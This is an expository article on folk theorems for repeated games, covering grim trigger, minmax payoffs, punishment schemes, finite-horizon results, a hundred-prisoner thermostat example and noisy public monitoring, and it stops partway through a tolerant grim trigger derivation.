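# Folk theorems for repeated games with imperfect monitoring: why there are so many equilibria, and when that helps

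## Repeated games and what a folk theorem says

In game theory, a repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same situation round after round and can react to what happened before. Economists use repeated games to study price-fixing cartels, firms and their regular suppliers, and governments that want lenders to believe their promises. A folk theorem says, roughly, that if the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to can arise in equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. The original versions assume that players see each other's actions. Under imperfect monitoring, they see only a signal, such as a price or a sales figure, that chance also affects, and they have to judge from it whether somebody has cheated.

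### One round, and then many

The *stage game* is the one-round game that the players repeat. In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, Wolitzky (2024) uses a partnership in which two people choose simultaneously whether to work or shirk. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 works | Player 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
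| **Player 1 works** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 shirks** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the table, working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does, so each partner does better by shirking. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. This game has only one when it is played once, in which both partners shirk and get 0, although each would get 2 if both worked.

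Now suppose the partners meet every month, with no known last month. The open end matters because in a known last month both would shirk, since nothing could follow. Threatening to shirk in that month as a punishment would then be empty, so both would shirk in the month before as well. Rubinstein (1979) explains in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* that the same argument applies to every earlier month.

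The *discount factor* δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It is near 1 for patient players. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, attributes discounting to impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. With a rate of time preference ρ and a probability ω that there is no next round, δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 5 per cent a round and ω is 10 per cent, δ is about 0.86.

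To compare a whole stream of payoffs with a single round, game theorists multiply its discounted sum by (1 − δ). The result is the *average payoff*:

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is the payoff in the first round, u₂ in the second, and so on. A partner who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2. A partner who gets 3 once and nothing afterwards has 3(1 − δ), which is 0.3 when δ is 0.9 and only 0.03 when δ is 0.99. A single good round counts for less and less as patience grows, while a lasting change keeps its full weight. It often helps to split the stream after the current round: the average payoff is (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the *continuation payoff*, the average payoff that the player expects from the next round on, given what has happened so far.

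A *history* is the record of past rounds, and a *strategy* is a rule that specifies an action after every possible history. One strategy is to always shirk, and another, called *grim trigger*, is to work until someone shirks and then shirk forever. Each round of the partnership has four possible outcomes, so a plan for the first three rounds must cover 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, and each partner has 2²¹ such plans, more than two million.

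### The payoffs that are open to the players

A payoff combination is *feasible* if some mix of stage-game outcomes produces it. In the partnership, the feasible combinations fill the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (−1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, −1). For example, the point (2.5, 0.5) is halfway between (2, 2) and (3, −1). The partners can get close to it by alternating months in which both work with months in which player 2 works alone. They can reach it exactly by choosing between the two with a coin toss that both see before each round.

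Only some feasible combinations can last, because a player can always refuse to be exploited. The *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the partnership, player 2's harshest action is to shirk, and player 1's best response is to shirk too, which yields 0. So each partner's minmax payoff is 0, and no equilibrium of the one-shot or repeated game gives a partner less than that on average. A combination that gives every player at least the minmax payoff is *individually rational*.

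Together, the two conditions cut off the corners of the figure where someone ends up below 0, leaving a kite with corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). At (8/3, 0), the partners work together a third of the time and player 2 works alone the rest, so player 2's gains and losses cancel and player 1 gets everything the arrangement produces.

### The statement

In words, the folk theorem is that patient players can sustain any payoff combination inside the kite, or inside the corresponding set of whatever game they are playing. The exact version for observed actions reads:

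*For every payoff combination v strictly inside the feasible and individually rational set, there is a number δ\* below 1 such that, for every discount factor δ between δ\* and 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are v.*

The theorem fixes v first, then the threshold δ\*, which may differ from one v to another, and only then the discount factor δ and the strategies, which may change with δ. It therefore does not establish that a single threshold works for every point inside the set, and with noisy signals that stronger claim is usually false. Wolitzky notes that players who see only noisy signals usually cannot reach an efficient point such as (2, 2) exactly at any δ below 1. Getting ever closer to such a point then requires a δ ever closer to 1, so the theorem becomes one about approximation. Approximation may be needed even when actions are observed.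 Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, remark that without a public coin toss the players may only get within some small ε of v, since they have to play each outcome a whole number of times.

The condition "strictly inside" matters too. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, gives a three-player example. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, with 1 going to the winner and 0 to the loser. Player 3 has no choice to make and gets 1 at just one of the four outcomes. The combination (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is feasible and individually rational. But players 1 and 2 always share a total of 1, and each can secure 1/2, so every individually rational combination gives both of them their minmax payoff. Since no threat can push them lower, they randomise evenly in every round, whatever the discount factor,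 and player 3 gets 1/4 rather than 1/2. The theorem does not apply because the payoff set is flat and has no interior.

### What the statement leaves open

The theorem does not select an equilibrium. Both partners shirking in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game at any δ, even when they are patient enough for (2, 2) to be available as well. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the typical set of equilibrium outcomes as essentially unrestricted. No observer ever sees average payoffs over an infinite future, but Rasmusen extends the point to observable behaviour. He proves that, for sufficiently patient players and under mild conditions on the game, any sequence of actions over any finite number of rounds fits some equilibrium, even if a player earns less than the minmax payoff in some of those rounds.

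The theorem also gives no general threshold for how patient players must be, because the threshold depends on the game, sometimes heavily. In Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), one player, Rowena, divides money with another, Colin. She can give each of them 10, or take 100 and leave him 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose he threatens to cancel forever after one greedy division. Taking the 100 then gains Rowena 90 once but costs her 10 in every later round. That loss is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, so the threat deters her only if δ is at least 0.9. For n firms that sell the same product and threaten a permanent price war, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions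 to Game Theory* (2005). Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies that fit one another, but the folk theorem doesn't explain how players come to coordinate on the same one. Thomas Schelling thought that formal deduction could not settle which understandings people would reach, any more than it could prove a joke funny, and that psychological experiments might help. Wolitzky acknowledges that analysts sometimes just assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium where one exists. That assumption is less realistic for a cartel, because the required strategies can be intricate, and firms that follow them have probably talked.

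### Where the theorem came from

The folk theorem got its name because it was folklore whose authorship no one explicitly claimed, as Rosenmüller explains in *Folk Theorems*. During the 1950s, several game theorists conjectured that rational players would cooperate in games like the partnership if play went on long enough, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. According to Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, Robert Aumann gave the first formal definition of the infinitely repeated game in 1959 and used it to prove a theorem that covers deviations by groups of players as well as by individuals.

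Nash equilibrium tests strategies only along the path that the players actually follow, so it can allow threats that nobody would carry out. Colin's threat to cancel for ever is one, because cancelling gives him 0 a round and accepting the greedy division would give him 1. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring that no single player gains by departing from their strategy after any history, including histories that should not occur.

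Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat that meets this requirement: after any deviation, everyone returns to the one-shot equilibrium forever. Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame perfect. The threat sustains payoffs that give everyone more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In the partnership, no threat could be harsher, because the one-shot equilibrium gives (0, 0), which is also the minmax point. But firms that compete by choosing how much to produce typically earn a profit in the one-shot equilibrium, while rivals who flood the market can drive a firm's profit to zero. Friedman's threat cannot hold a firm to a profit between these two levels.

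Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-term competition*, proved a folk theorem with credible threats for players who do not discount future payoffs. They had the proof in 1976, when Ariel Rubinstein independently found a similar one, but both papers were published only in 1994. Players without discounting compare long-run averages, which a punishment of finite length does not lower, so they lose nothing by carrying out a threat. Rubinstein considered it a drawback that this way of measuring payoffs ignores any finite stretch of time.

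Real players discount, if only a little, so it matters whether results for δ = 1 also hold approximately for δ = 0.99. Fudenberg and Maskin found games in which some equilibrium payoffs of the undiscounted game cannot be approximated with discounting, even as δ approaches 1. These games are degenerate, though. The theorem always carries over to discounting with two players, and with three or more it carries over when the payoff set has full dimension, meaning that it is not flat like the one in Sorin's example.

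### What the players see

These results all assume that players know what the others did. Fudenberg and Maskin already pointed to work by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin on two-player games with hidden moves and chance outcomes, where, as δ tends to 1, the equilibrium payoffs may not approach those at δ = 1. So the folk theorem has to be restated according to what players learn about past actions, which economists call *monitoring*.

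Under *perfect monitoring*, every player sees every action. For example, when firms announce their prices openly, they can all see if one undercuts the others.

Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same noisy signal. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members each choose how much to produce and cannot see the others' output. They all see the market price, which is the normal price for their total output multiplied by a random demand shock that no firm observes. A low price may therefore mean that someone overproduced or only that demand was weak. The partnership becomes a game of this kind if neither partner can watch the other work but both see whether the month's project succeeded, which is more likely when more of them work.

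The usual approach, which Wolitzky spells out, is to treat the numbers in the payoff table as expected values. What a partner actually receives in a given month depends only on that partner's own action and the signal, so the partner learns nothing more from the money. Otherwise, a partner who worked and saw −1 on a bank statement would know that the other had shirked.

*Private monitoring* is the general case, in which each player may receive a separate signal. The standard example comes from *A Theory of Oligopoly*, in which Stigler (1964) asked how a cartel could police secret price cuts. Rivals may not hear of a discount to a single large buyer. They do notice their own customers leaving, but some customers leave anyway. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before the loss looked suspicious, which he set at one standard deviation above the normal loss. With two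 sellers and twenty established buyers, each with a 95 per cent chance of staying with the usual supplier, a seller can add 6.9 per cent to its sales unnoticed. With a hundred buyers the figure falls to 3.1 per cent, because chance departures average out. With twenty buyers and only an 80 per cent chance of staying, it rises to 12.6 per cent.

Stigler treated detection as a statistical problem and did not derive equilibrium strategies. These are hard to find because the sellers have no common record. When the market price collapses in Green and Porter's cartel, every firm knows that the others have seen it too, so they can all change their behavior together. A seller in Stigler's market who starts a price war over lost customers cannot count on the others to recognize it as punishment.

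## How threats sustain outcomes when actions are observed, and why so many equilibria exist

Under perfect monitoring, unlike in Stigler's market, all players share a record of past actions, so they can threaten to punish what a player did rather than what they suspect. The threat works if a player would lose more from the punishment than they would gain by deviating, and if the others would carry it out.

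### Grim trigger in the partnership

Suppose both partners use grim trigger, so that each works until someone shirks and then shirks forever. A partner who keeps working gets 2 every month. One who shirks gets 3 this month and 0 from then on, for an average payoff of 3(1 − δ). Working is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

This requires little patience. Partners with a rate of time preference of 5 per cent a month would keep working even if each month had a 65 per cent chance of being the last. The lone worker's payoff of −1 doesn't affect the threshold, because a partner who shirks never receives it. In Rasmusen's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and a lone defector gets only 8, so the threshold falls to 0.125.

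The partners would also carry out the threat. Once someone has shirked, each expects the other to shirk in every later month, so working would lower a partner's payoff by 1 now and change nothing afterwards. Grim trigger is therefore subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/3.

Milder threats work only if the partners are more patient. If they shirk for only one month after an offence and then cooperate again, the offender gains 1 now and loses 2 next month, so the threat deters only if δ is at least 1/2. With two months of shirking, the threshold is about 0.37.

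Rasmusen points out that tit-for-tat, which looks like an even gentler version of the same idea, is usually not subgame perfect. A tit-for-tat player works in the first month and then copies whatever the other did last. After a lone shirk, two such players alternate, with one shirking while the other works. In the partnership, the injured partner would get 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on by retaliating, and 2 every month by continuing to work. Retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most 1/3, while deterring the first shirk requires δ to be at least 1/3, so tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3.

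### Why it is enough to check one round at a time

The calculation for grim trigger covered only a partner who shirks once and then returns to the strategy, not one with a more elaborate plan, such as shirking every third month. The *one-shot deviation principle* justifies this shortcut: a combination of strategies is subgame perfect if no player, after any history, gains by departing from their strategy for a single round and then returning to it. What grim trigger prescribes depends only on whether anyone has shirked, so two checks cover the infinitely many possible histories.

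To see why the principle holds, suppose that a complicated plan raises a partner's average payoff by 0.1 when δ is 0.9. Payoffs in the partnership differ by at most 4, and the rounds after the fiftieth have a total weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so they can change the average by at most about 0.02. A partner who follows the plan for fifty rounds and then returns to the original strategy therefore still gains at least about 0.08. This shortened plan has a last departure, and the proof in the lecture handout *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* begins there. If that departure is profitable by itself, it is a profitable one-round deviation. If it isn't, the partner can drop it at no loss and check the one before. Because the shortened plan is profitable, this search must eventually find a single round in which departing is profitable.

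The argument requires that the distant future matter little, a property that Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls continuity at infinity. For example, suppose a player chooses a or b in every round and gets 1 for choosing a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gives 0, and no single switch to a improves on it, even though always choosing a would give 1. Discounting rules out such cases.

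### Punishing when it hurts the punisher

Grim trigger is easy to enforce because mutual shirking is an equilibrium of the one-round game. To hold a player below the one-shot equilibrium payoff, which Friedman's threat cannot do, the others have to punish with actions that they would rather not take. Fudenberg and Maskin show the difficulty in a small game:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
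|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Here each player does better with C than with D, whatever the other does, so both play C in the one-shot equilibrium and get 1. But a player who chooses D can hold the other to 0, so the minmax payoff is 0, and a folk theorem for this game has to cover outcomes as bad as 0.1 each. The players average 0.1 each if they use a weighted coin that both can see to play (C, C) 55 per cent of the time and (D, D) otherwise.

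A player who chooses C when the coin calls for D gets 0 rather than −1, a gain of 1, so a threat is needed to deter this. The obvious threat, which Aumann and Shapley, and Rubinstein, used for players who do not discount future payoffs, is that the other player will choose D until the gain is gone. The deviator then gets 0 a round rather than 0.1, so this takes ten rounds. But the punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds and will accept that only under threat of a much longer punishment, of about 220 rounds. Whoever has to inflict that punishment must be threatened with one of about 4,600 rounds, and so on.

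Without discounting, the lengthening chain of punishments causes no problem. With a δ of 0.99, even an endless loss of 0.1 a round is worth only about 10 today, while the punisher loses about 20 by carrying out the first ten-round punishment. The threat of a second punishment therefore can't make the punisher carry out the first. A higher δ only moves this failure to a later punishment, and Fudenberg and Maskin show that no δ below 1 makes every punishment in the chain credible.

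A loop of punishments can replace the chain. After any deviation by either player, both players hold each other to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. In this game, a single round of (D, D) is enough. A player who chooses C when D is due gains 1 now and gets −1 instead of 0.1 in the next round. The calculation is the same whether D was due because of the coin or the punishment, so the single condition 1.1δ ≥ 1 covers both cases. A δ of about 0.91 therefore sustains an outcome that the chain could not sustain at 0.99.

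In other games the punishment may have to last longer. It must be long enough to cancel the best one-round gain. It must also be short enough that a player at the start of it still expects to average more than the minmax payoff, since otherwise the player would do better to resist in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that with two sufficiently patient players, some length always meets both conditions.

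### Three or more players

Two players can each hold the other down at the same time. With three or more, there may be no combination of actions that holds everybody down at once, so the others have to single out the deviator, and they need a reason to go along with it. Fudenberg and Maskin provide one by rewarding the punishers afterwards. Set every minmax payoff to 0, let *v* be the target payoffs, and choose a second point *v′* inside the individually rational set that gives every player less than *v* does. The strategies are:

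1. Play the actions that yield *v*. If player *j* alone deviates, go to step 2.
2. Hold *j* to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then go to step 3.
3. From then on, play actions that give *j* the payoff *v′ⱼ* and give every other player *i* a little more than *v′ᵢ*, by an amount ε.

If player *k* alone deviates during step 2 or 3, the players restart step 2 with *k* as the target.

A punishment of *T* rounds is long enough when (*T* + 1)*v′ⱼ* exceeds the best payoff that *j* can get in any single round. If that best payoff is 10 and *v′ⱼ* is 2, five rounds are enough. Player *j* has no reason to deviate during the punishment, because *j* is already playing a best reply and a deviation only postpones the move to step 3. A punisher *i* who refuses to take part avoids some low-payoff rounds but ends up with *v′ᵢ* forever instead of *v′ᵢ* + ε. As δ approaches 1, the loss from a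 fixed number of rounds shrinks to zero in average payoff while the gain of ε does not, so patient players punish.

Step 3 uses the full-dimension condition. For each player, there must be a feasible payoff combination that raises every other player's payoff but not this player's, and a payoff set with fewer dimensions than there are players may not contain one. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the theorem fails. Three players each choose between two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no equilibrium gives less than 1/4 at any δ.

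Among any three players, two must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2. The third player can choose that option too and get at least 1/4 this round. Let *a* be the worst equilibrium payoff. The third player can then get at least 1/4 this round and at least *a* afterwards, so *a* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, and hence *a* ≥ 1/4. The other two cannot make the third player worse off later without hurting themselves equally, because all three always receive the same payoff.

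Full dimension is more than the proof requires. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replaced it with the condition that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are never a rescaled version of another's. They reason that the players must be able to threaten a punisher who refuses to punish with something worse than punishing, which is impossible if the punisher's and the original deviator's payoffs always rise and fall together. The condition only compares pairs of players because an equilibrium has to deter one person at a time, first the original deviator and then a punisher who refuses. It is also necessary in the wide class of games where no two players can be at their worst attainable payoff at the same time. Abreu, Dutta and Smith also suggest a fix for a small error that Peter Sorensen of MIT had pointed out to them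 in the 1986 proof, which overlooked target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

For games that fail even this test, Benoît and Krishna use Quan Wen's version of the folk theorem, which groups players with equivalent payoffs and replaces the minmax with the *effective minmax*. This is the lowest payoff to which the group can be held when the member who can gain most by deviating does so. In the three-player example the effective minmax is 1/4, and the folk theorem holds for payoffs above that level.

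The harshest punishment sometimes requires randomising, as in matching pennies, where a predictable opponent is easy to beat. The other players see the chosen action but not its probability, so a punisher could play the more pleasant action too often. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by adjusting the reward in step 3. They reduce each punisher's later payoff by exactly what the punisher gained from playing actions with higher payoffs during the punishment, which leaves the punisher indifferent among the actions. But the adjustment depends on the precise value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) proves that strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ cannot use this device. They can still sustain a large set of payoffs, but a smaller one than in the usual folk theorem.

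### Why there are so many equilibria

The partners face the same choices and payoffs every month, regardless of what they did before. The payoffs alone therefore don't determine how a partner will respond next month to a shirk, and that response depends on what the partners expect of each other. Both shirk if each expects the other to shirk whatever happens, and both work if each expects the other to play grim trigger. Each pair of expectations is self-confirming when δ is at least 1/3.

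The same freedom produces much odder patterns. Rasmusen obtains any finite sequence of actions by attaching a good equilibrium to the end of it and a bad one to any departure from it. Suppose player 2 is to work alone for three months, after which both partners work, and that both will shirk forever if either departs from this plan. Someone who watched only the first three months would see player 1 exploiting player 2. But player 2 gets −1 three times and then 2 in every later month, which beats refusing if 3δ³ ≥ 1, so a δ of 0.7 is enough.

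More equilibria exist because players can be induced to carry out punishments that are unattractive in themselves. In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, no one wants to play D for its own sake, but a player will do so if refusing would bring on another round of (D, D). Punishments can therefore be much harsher than a return to the one-shot equilibrium, and harsher punishments sustain more outcomes, including some that everybody dislikes. The average payoff of 0.1 is one such outcome, since both players would get 1 if they ignored the past.

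Players have no incentive to move to a better equilibrium one at a time, because no one gains by deviating alone from an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, players ignore any deviation made by two or more players at once, which is allowed because the definition of equilibrium considers only lone deviations. In the partnership, both partners would gain by switching together from constant shirking to grim trigger, but constant shirking is still an equilibrium because a partner who starts to work alone gets −1.

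Finally, the game has no known last round from which to reason backwards. Rasmusen compares a game that lasts exactly eight rounds with one that has a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round, and so lasts eight rounds on average. Players who reach round 8 of the second game still expect eight rounds, including the current one. In the first game, they know that round 8 is the last. Reasoning back from that round eliminates every equilibrium in the partnership except constant shirking. For any stage game with a single equilibrium, the same reasoning leaves only the repetition of that equilibrium.

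An infinite horizon isn't enough to prevent this, as Benoît and Krishna show with a partnership-like game in which δ declines over time. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone cooperator gets −3 and a lone defector gets *x*. The discount factor in round *t* is 1/2 + γᵗ/2, so when γ is near 1 it starts near 1 but falls towards 1/2. Grim trigger requires a δ of at least 1 − 2/*x*. If *x* is 4, the requirement is 1/2. The discount factor never gets that low, so the folk theorem holds for γ near 1. If *x* is 5, the requirement is 0.6. Eventually δ falls below this for good and cooperation becomes impossible, so the backward reasoning starts from that point instead of from a last round. The only equilibrium payoff is then 0 for both players, however close γ is to 1.

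### What several one-shot equilibria do to a known ending

Cooperation can survive a known last round if that round has both a better and a worse equilibrium. Suppose each partner can also pull out for a month, which leaves both with −2 whatever the other does. Both pulling out is then a second equilibrium of the one-month game, since neither partner can change the result alone. In a partnership that lasts exactly twelve months, the partners can plan to work for eleven months and shirk in the twelfth, with both pulling out for the rest of the year if anyone shirks early. A partner who shirks in month 11 gains 1 that month and loses 2 in month 12, so the plan is an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/2. Without the option to pull out, they would shirk all year.

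Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, turned this into a folk theorem by showing that, under weak conditions, equilibria of a long enough finite game approximate every feasible and individually rational payoff. In a final block of rounds, the players play good one-shot equilibria if no one has deviated, and otherwise the one-shot equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. The block's length does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game it hardly affects the average payoff.

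Their 1985 proof assumed that every player has two different one-shot equilibrium payoffs. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that it can be enough for one player to have them. In his three-player example, only player 3 does, with payoffs of 2 and 3. The others can therefore induce player 3 to take an unattractive action for a while shortly before the end. This lowers player 2's payoff in the equilibrium between players 1 and 2 from 2 to 1, so the others can now influence player 2 as well. Once players 2 and 3 can both be influenced, player 1's payoff can also vary. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one equilibrium payoff once the game lasts 5 rounds, and player 1 once it lasts 19. Smith also proves that if such a chain never reaches some player, that player gets the same one-shot equilibrium payoff in every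 equilibrium, no matter how long the game is.

A little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation, as a second equilibrium can. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy" and following a fixed plan regardless of payoffs. Take the original partnership with a known end, no discounting, and a 10 per cent chance that the other partner is committed to grim trigger. A partner who shirks gets at most 3 in all. One who works with *k* months left gets 2*k* in the 10 per cent case and loses at most 1 in the other, for an expected payoff of at least 0.2*k* − 0.9. That exceeds 3 when at least 20 months remain, so there is an equilibrium in which even ordinary partners work until about 20 months before the end. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold is 200 months.

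Fudenberg and Maskin thought the approach might help in choosing among equilibria, because one could ask what kind of craziness each equilibrium required. Benoît and Krishna showed that a single kind, a player who is indifferent among all outcomes, sustains every payoff in the folk theorem. This indifference, which they suggest calling senility, need only appear towards the end of the game.

### A hundred dials

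The blog post *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) gives an extreme example of these ideas. A hundred prisoners each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings, and each prisoner's payoff in a round is minus the temperature. No one dies of the heat. Any prisoner can lower the temperature a little in a given round by turning the dial down to 30, so in the one-round game everyone chooses 30.

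In the repeated game, suppose everyone sets their dial to a target that starts at 99. The next round's target is 100 if anyone sets a dial below the current target, and 99 otherwise. When the target is 99, a prisoner who turns down to 30 lowers the average by 69/100, a gain of 0.69 degrees, but everyone is at 100 instead of 99 in the next round, a loss of 1 degree. The discounted loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is at least 0.69. When the target is 100, turning down to 30 gains 0.70 degrees but keeps the target at 100 for another round, which is again a loss of 1 degree. So if δ is at least 0.70, no prisoner can gain from a one-round deviation after any history, and by the one-shot deviation principle the profile is subgame perfect.

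Other temperatures can be sustained too, and 99 is close to the hottest possible. Any prisoner can keep the dial at 30, which holds the temperature to 99.3 degrees even if the other 99 choose 100, so no equilibrium can be hotter than that on average. For a target temperature *x*, the same one-round punishment works if δ is at least 0.7/(100 − *x*). That means δ must be at least 0.35 for a target of 98 and 0.875 for a target of 99.2. A target of 30 needs no punishment.

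All the prisoners have the same payoffs, as in the three-player example, so the payoffs satisfy neither full dimensionality nor the weaker condition of Abreu and colleagues. The result still holds because the prisoners can all minmax one another at once by choosing 100. The effective minmax therefore equals the ordinary minmax, −99.3.

### What the objections reach

Many readers found the example absurd, and some thought it wrong, partly because of the punishment. The follow-up post *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* describes a simpler version in which any departure from 99 sends everyone to 100 forever. This strategy is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Once everyone is at 100 for good, a prisoner who turns a dial down gets 0.70 degrees of relief every round and no further penalty, so nobody would carry out the threat. A commenter on that post argued that no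 rule for punishing non-punishers could fix this, because the others cannot force anyone's temperature above 99.3. This mathematical objection is correct for permanent punishment but fails for the one-round version, in which the prisoners turn their dials up to 100 because doing so returns the temperature to 99.

The most common complaint was that no one has a reason to punish a person who has just made everybody cooler. In the earlier examples, players punish someone for taking advantage of them, so the threat looks like ordinary resentment. Under the theorem, a deviation is any action other than the expected one, whether or not it harms anyone. Each prisoner turns the dial up to 100 because the others will and because not doing so would prolong the heat. The complaint therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does count against using it to predict behavior, since people who want to cool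 down would probably read a low dial as an invitation to lower their own.

The equilibrium is also weak because, as one reader noted, a prisoner who stays at 99 and never joins in a punishment does just as well as the others, so long as nobody deviates. If enough prisoners came to behave this way, the threat would disappear without anyone having done worse. Occasional accidents with the dials would remove this weakness, because prisoners who failed to punish would then sometimes do worse.

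If two prisoners both stayed at 30, the temperature would fall to 98.6 even if the other 98 chose 100 forever. Both would be better off in every round than at 99, whatever their discount factor. Staying at 99 can still be an equilibrium because the definition tests only deviations by a single player. Some stricter equilibrium concepts also test joint deviations and rule it out. The theorem still holds, but anyone who expects the prisoners to stay at 99 also needs to explain why no two of them ever act together.

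*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* considers a single rebel who leaves the dial at 30 permanently. The target is then 100 in every round, so the others have no further punishment to fear. Each of them would do better at 30 too, and the arrangement collapses. Until others join, the rebel endures a temperature 0.3 degrees hotter than 99. In equilibrium, though, each prisoner takes the others' strategies as given, so the rebel expects no one to join, and the others expect even a prisoner who has stayed at 30 for fifty rounds to comply in the next. These expectations are consistent, but they require people to learn nothing from what they see, as one of jessicata's own characters concedes.

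The post then describes an arrangement that tolerates some disobedience. The target starts at 99 − *m*. In each later round it is 99 − *m* plus the number of prisoners who disobeyed in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. With *m* equal to 10, the target starts at 89. Ten permanent rebels would raise it to 99 for the other ninety, making the temperature 92.1 degrees, which is hotter than before. An eleventh who rebelled for one round would lower the temperature by 0.69 degrees, but the ninety would then raise it by 0.90 by turning up to 100. A somewhat cooler hell can withstand many rebels in this way, until *m* reaches about 30 and the penalty per rebel becomes too small. Groups can therefore get stuck even when a few members refuse to conform, although the example still relies on everyone else following the rule exactly.

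None of this explains how such a state could begin. A commenter on the follow-up post suggested that the prison might once have been freezing, so that high settings helped everyone and low settings deserved punishment, and that the rule then persisted after the reason for it was gone. Some taboos, at least, might work this way. Another commenter simulated agents that chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random setting, and the 99-degree rule. In each step an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, favoring those that had done better. In all ten runs every agent was at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents began with randomly chosen strategies, so the runs are weak evidence about whether a population that started at 99 would ever leave.

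## Punishment when the only evidence is a noisy public signal

The prisoners could read every dial, but suppose the partners learn only whether each month was good or bad, which is a public signal. In Wolitzky's version, the signal is good with probability *p* if both partners work, *q* if only one does, and *r* if neither does, where *p* > *q* > *r*. All three lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a month can be bad when both work or good when someone shirks. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, one month in ten is bad when both work, and two in ten when one shirks.

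Because the signal is noisy, the partners cannot quite reach the efficient outcome (2, 2). *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) gives the general argument. The partners never earn more than 4 between them in a month, so they can average 2 each only if both work every month, whatever the signals have been. But then a bad month has no consequences, and each partner would gain by shirking. Some bad months must therefore lead to something worse than (2, 2), and the partners have to decide how much worse.

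### Grim trigger and bad luck

Under grim trigger, the partners now work until the first bad month and then shirk forever. The threat still deters shirking if they are patient enough, because a shirk doubles the chance that cooperation ends this month. But a bad month will eventually come even if both partners always work, and they will then have to carry out the threat. With *p* at 0.9, cooperation lasts ten months on average.

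Let *v* be a partner's average payoff from this arrangement. Each gets 2 this month. With probability *p* they are in the same position next month, and otherwise they get 0 from then on. So *v* = 2(1 − δ) + δ*pv*, which gives

*v* = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ*p*).

With *p* at 0.9, this is 0.69 when δ is 0.95, 0.18 when δ is 0.99 and 0.02 when δ is 0.999, and it falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. More patient partners don't get a longer run of good months at the start, but they give more weight to the endless shirking that follows.

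### Forgiving some of the bad months

For patient partners, then, the threat is much harsher than necessary. Wolitzky softens it with a *tolerant grim trigger*. After a bad month, the partners toss a weighted coin that both can see. With probability φ they carry on as if the month had been good, and otherwise they shirk forever.

Let *v* now be the average payoff while they are still cooperating. After a bad month, a partner loses *v* from the next month on with probability 1 − φ, so the bad month costs an expected amount *L* = δ(1 − φ)*v*. A partner who shirks gains 1 this month, which is worth 1 − δ in average payoff, and raises the chance of a bad month by *p* − *q*. Working is at least as good if

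(*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ 1 − δ.

The partners want the smallest *L* that satisfies this, since they also pay it when a month is bad by chance. That is *L* = (1 − δ)/(*p* − *q*). A cooperating partner's payoff is then

*v* = 2(1 − δ) + δ*v* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Substituting for *L* and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

*v* = 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*).

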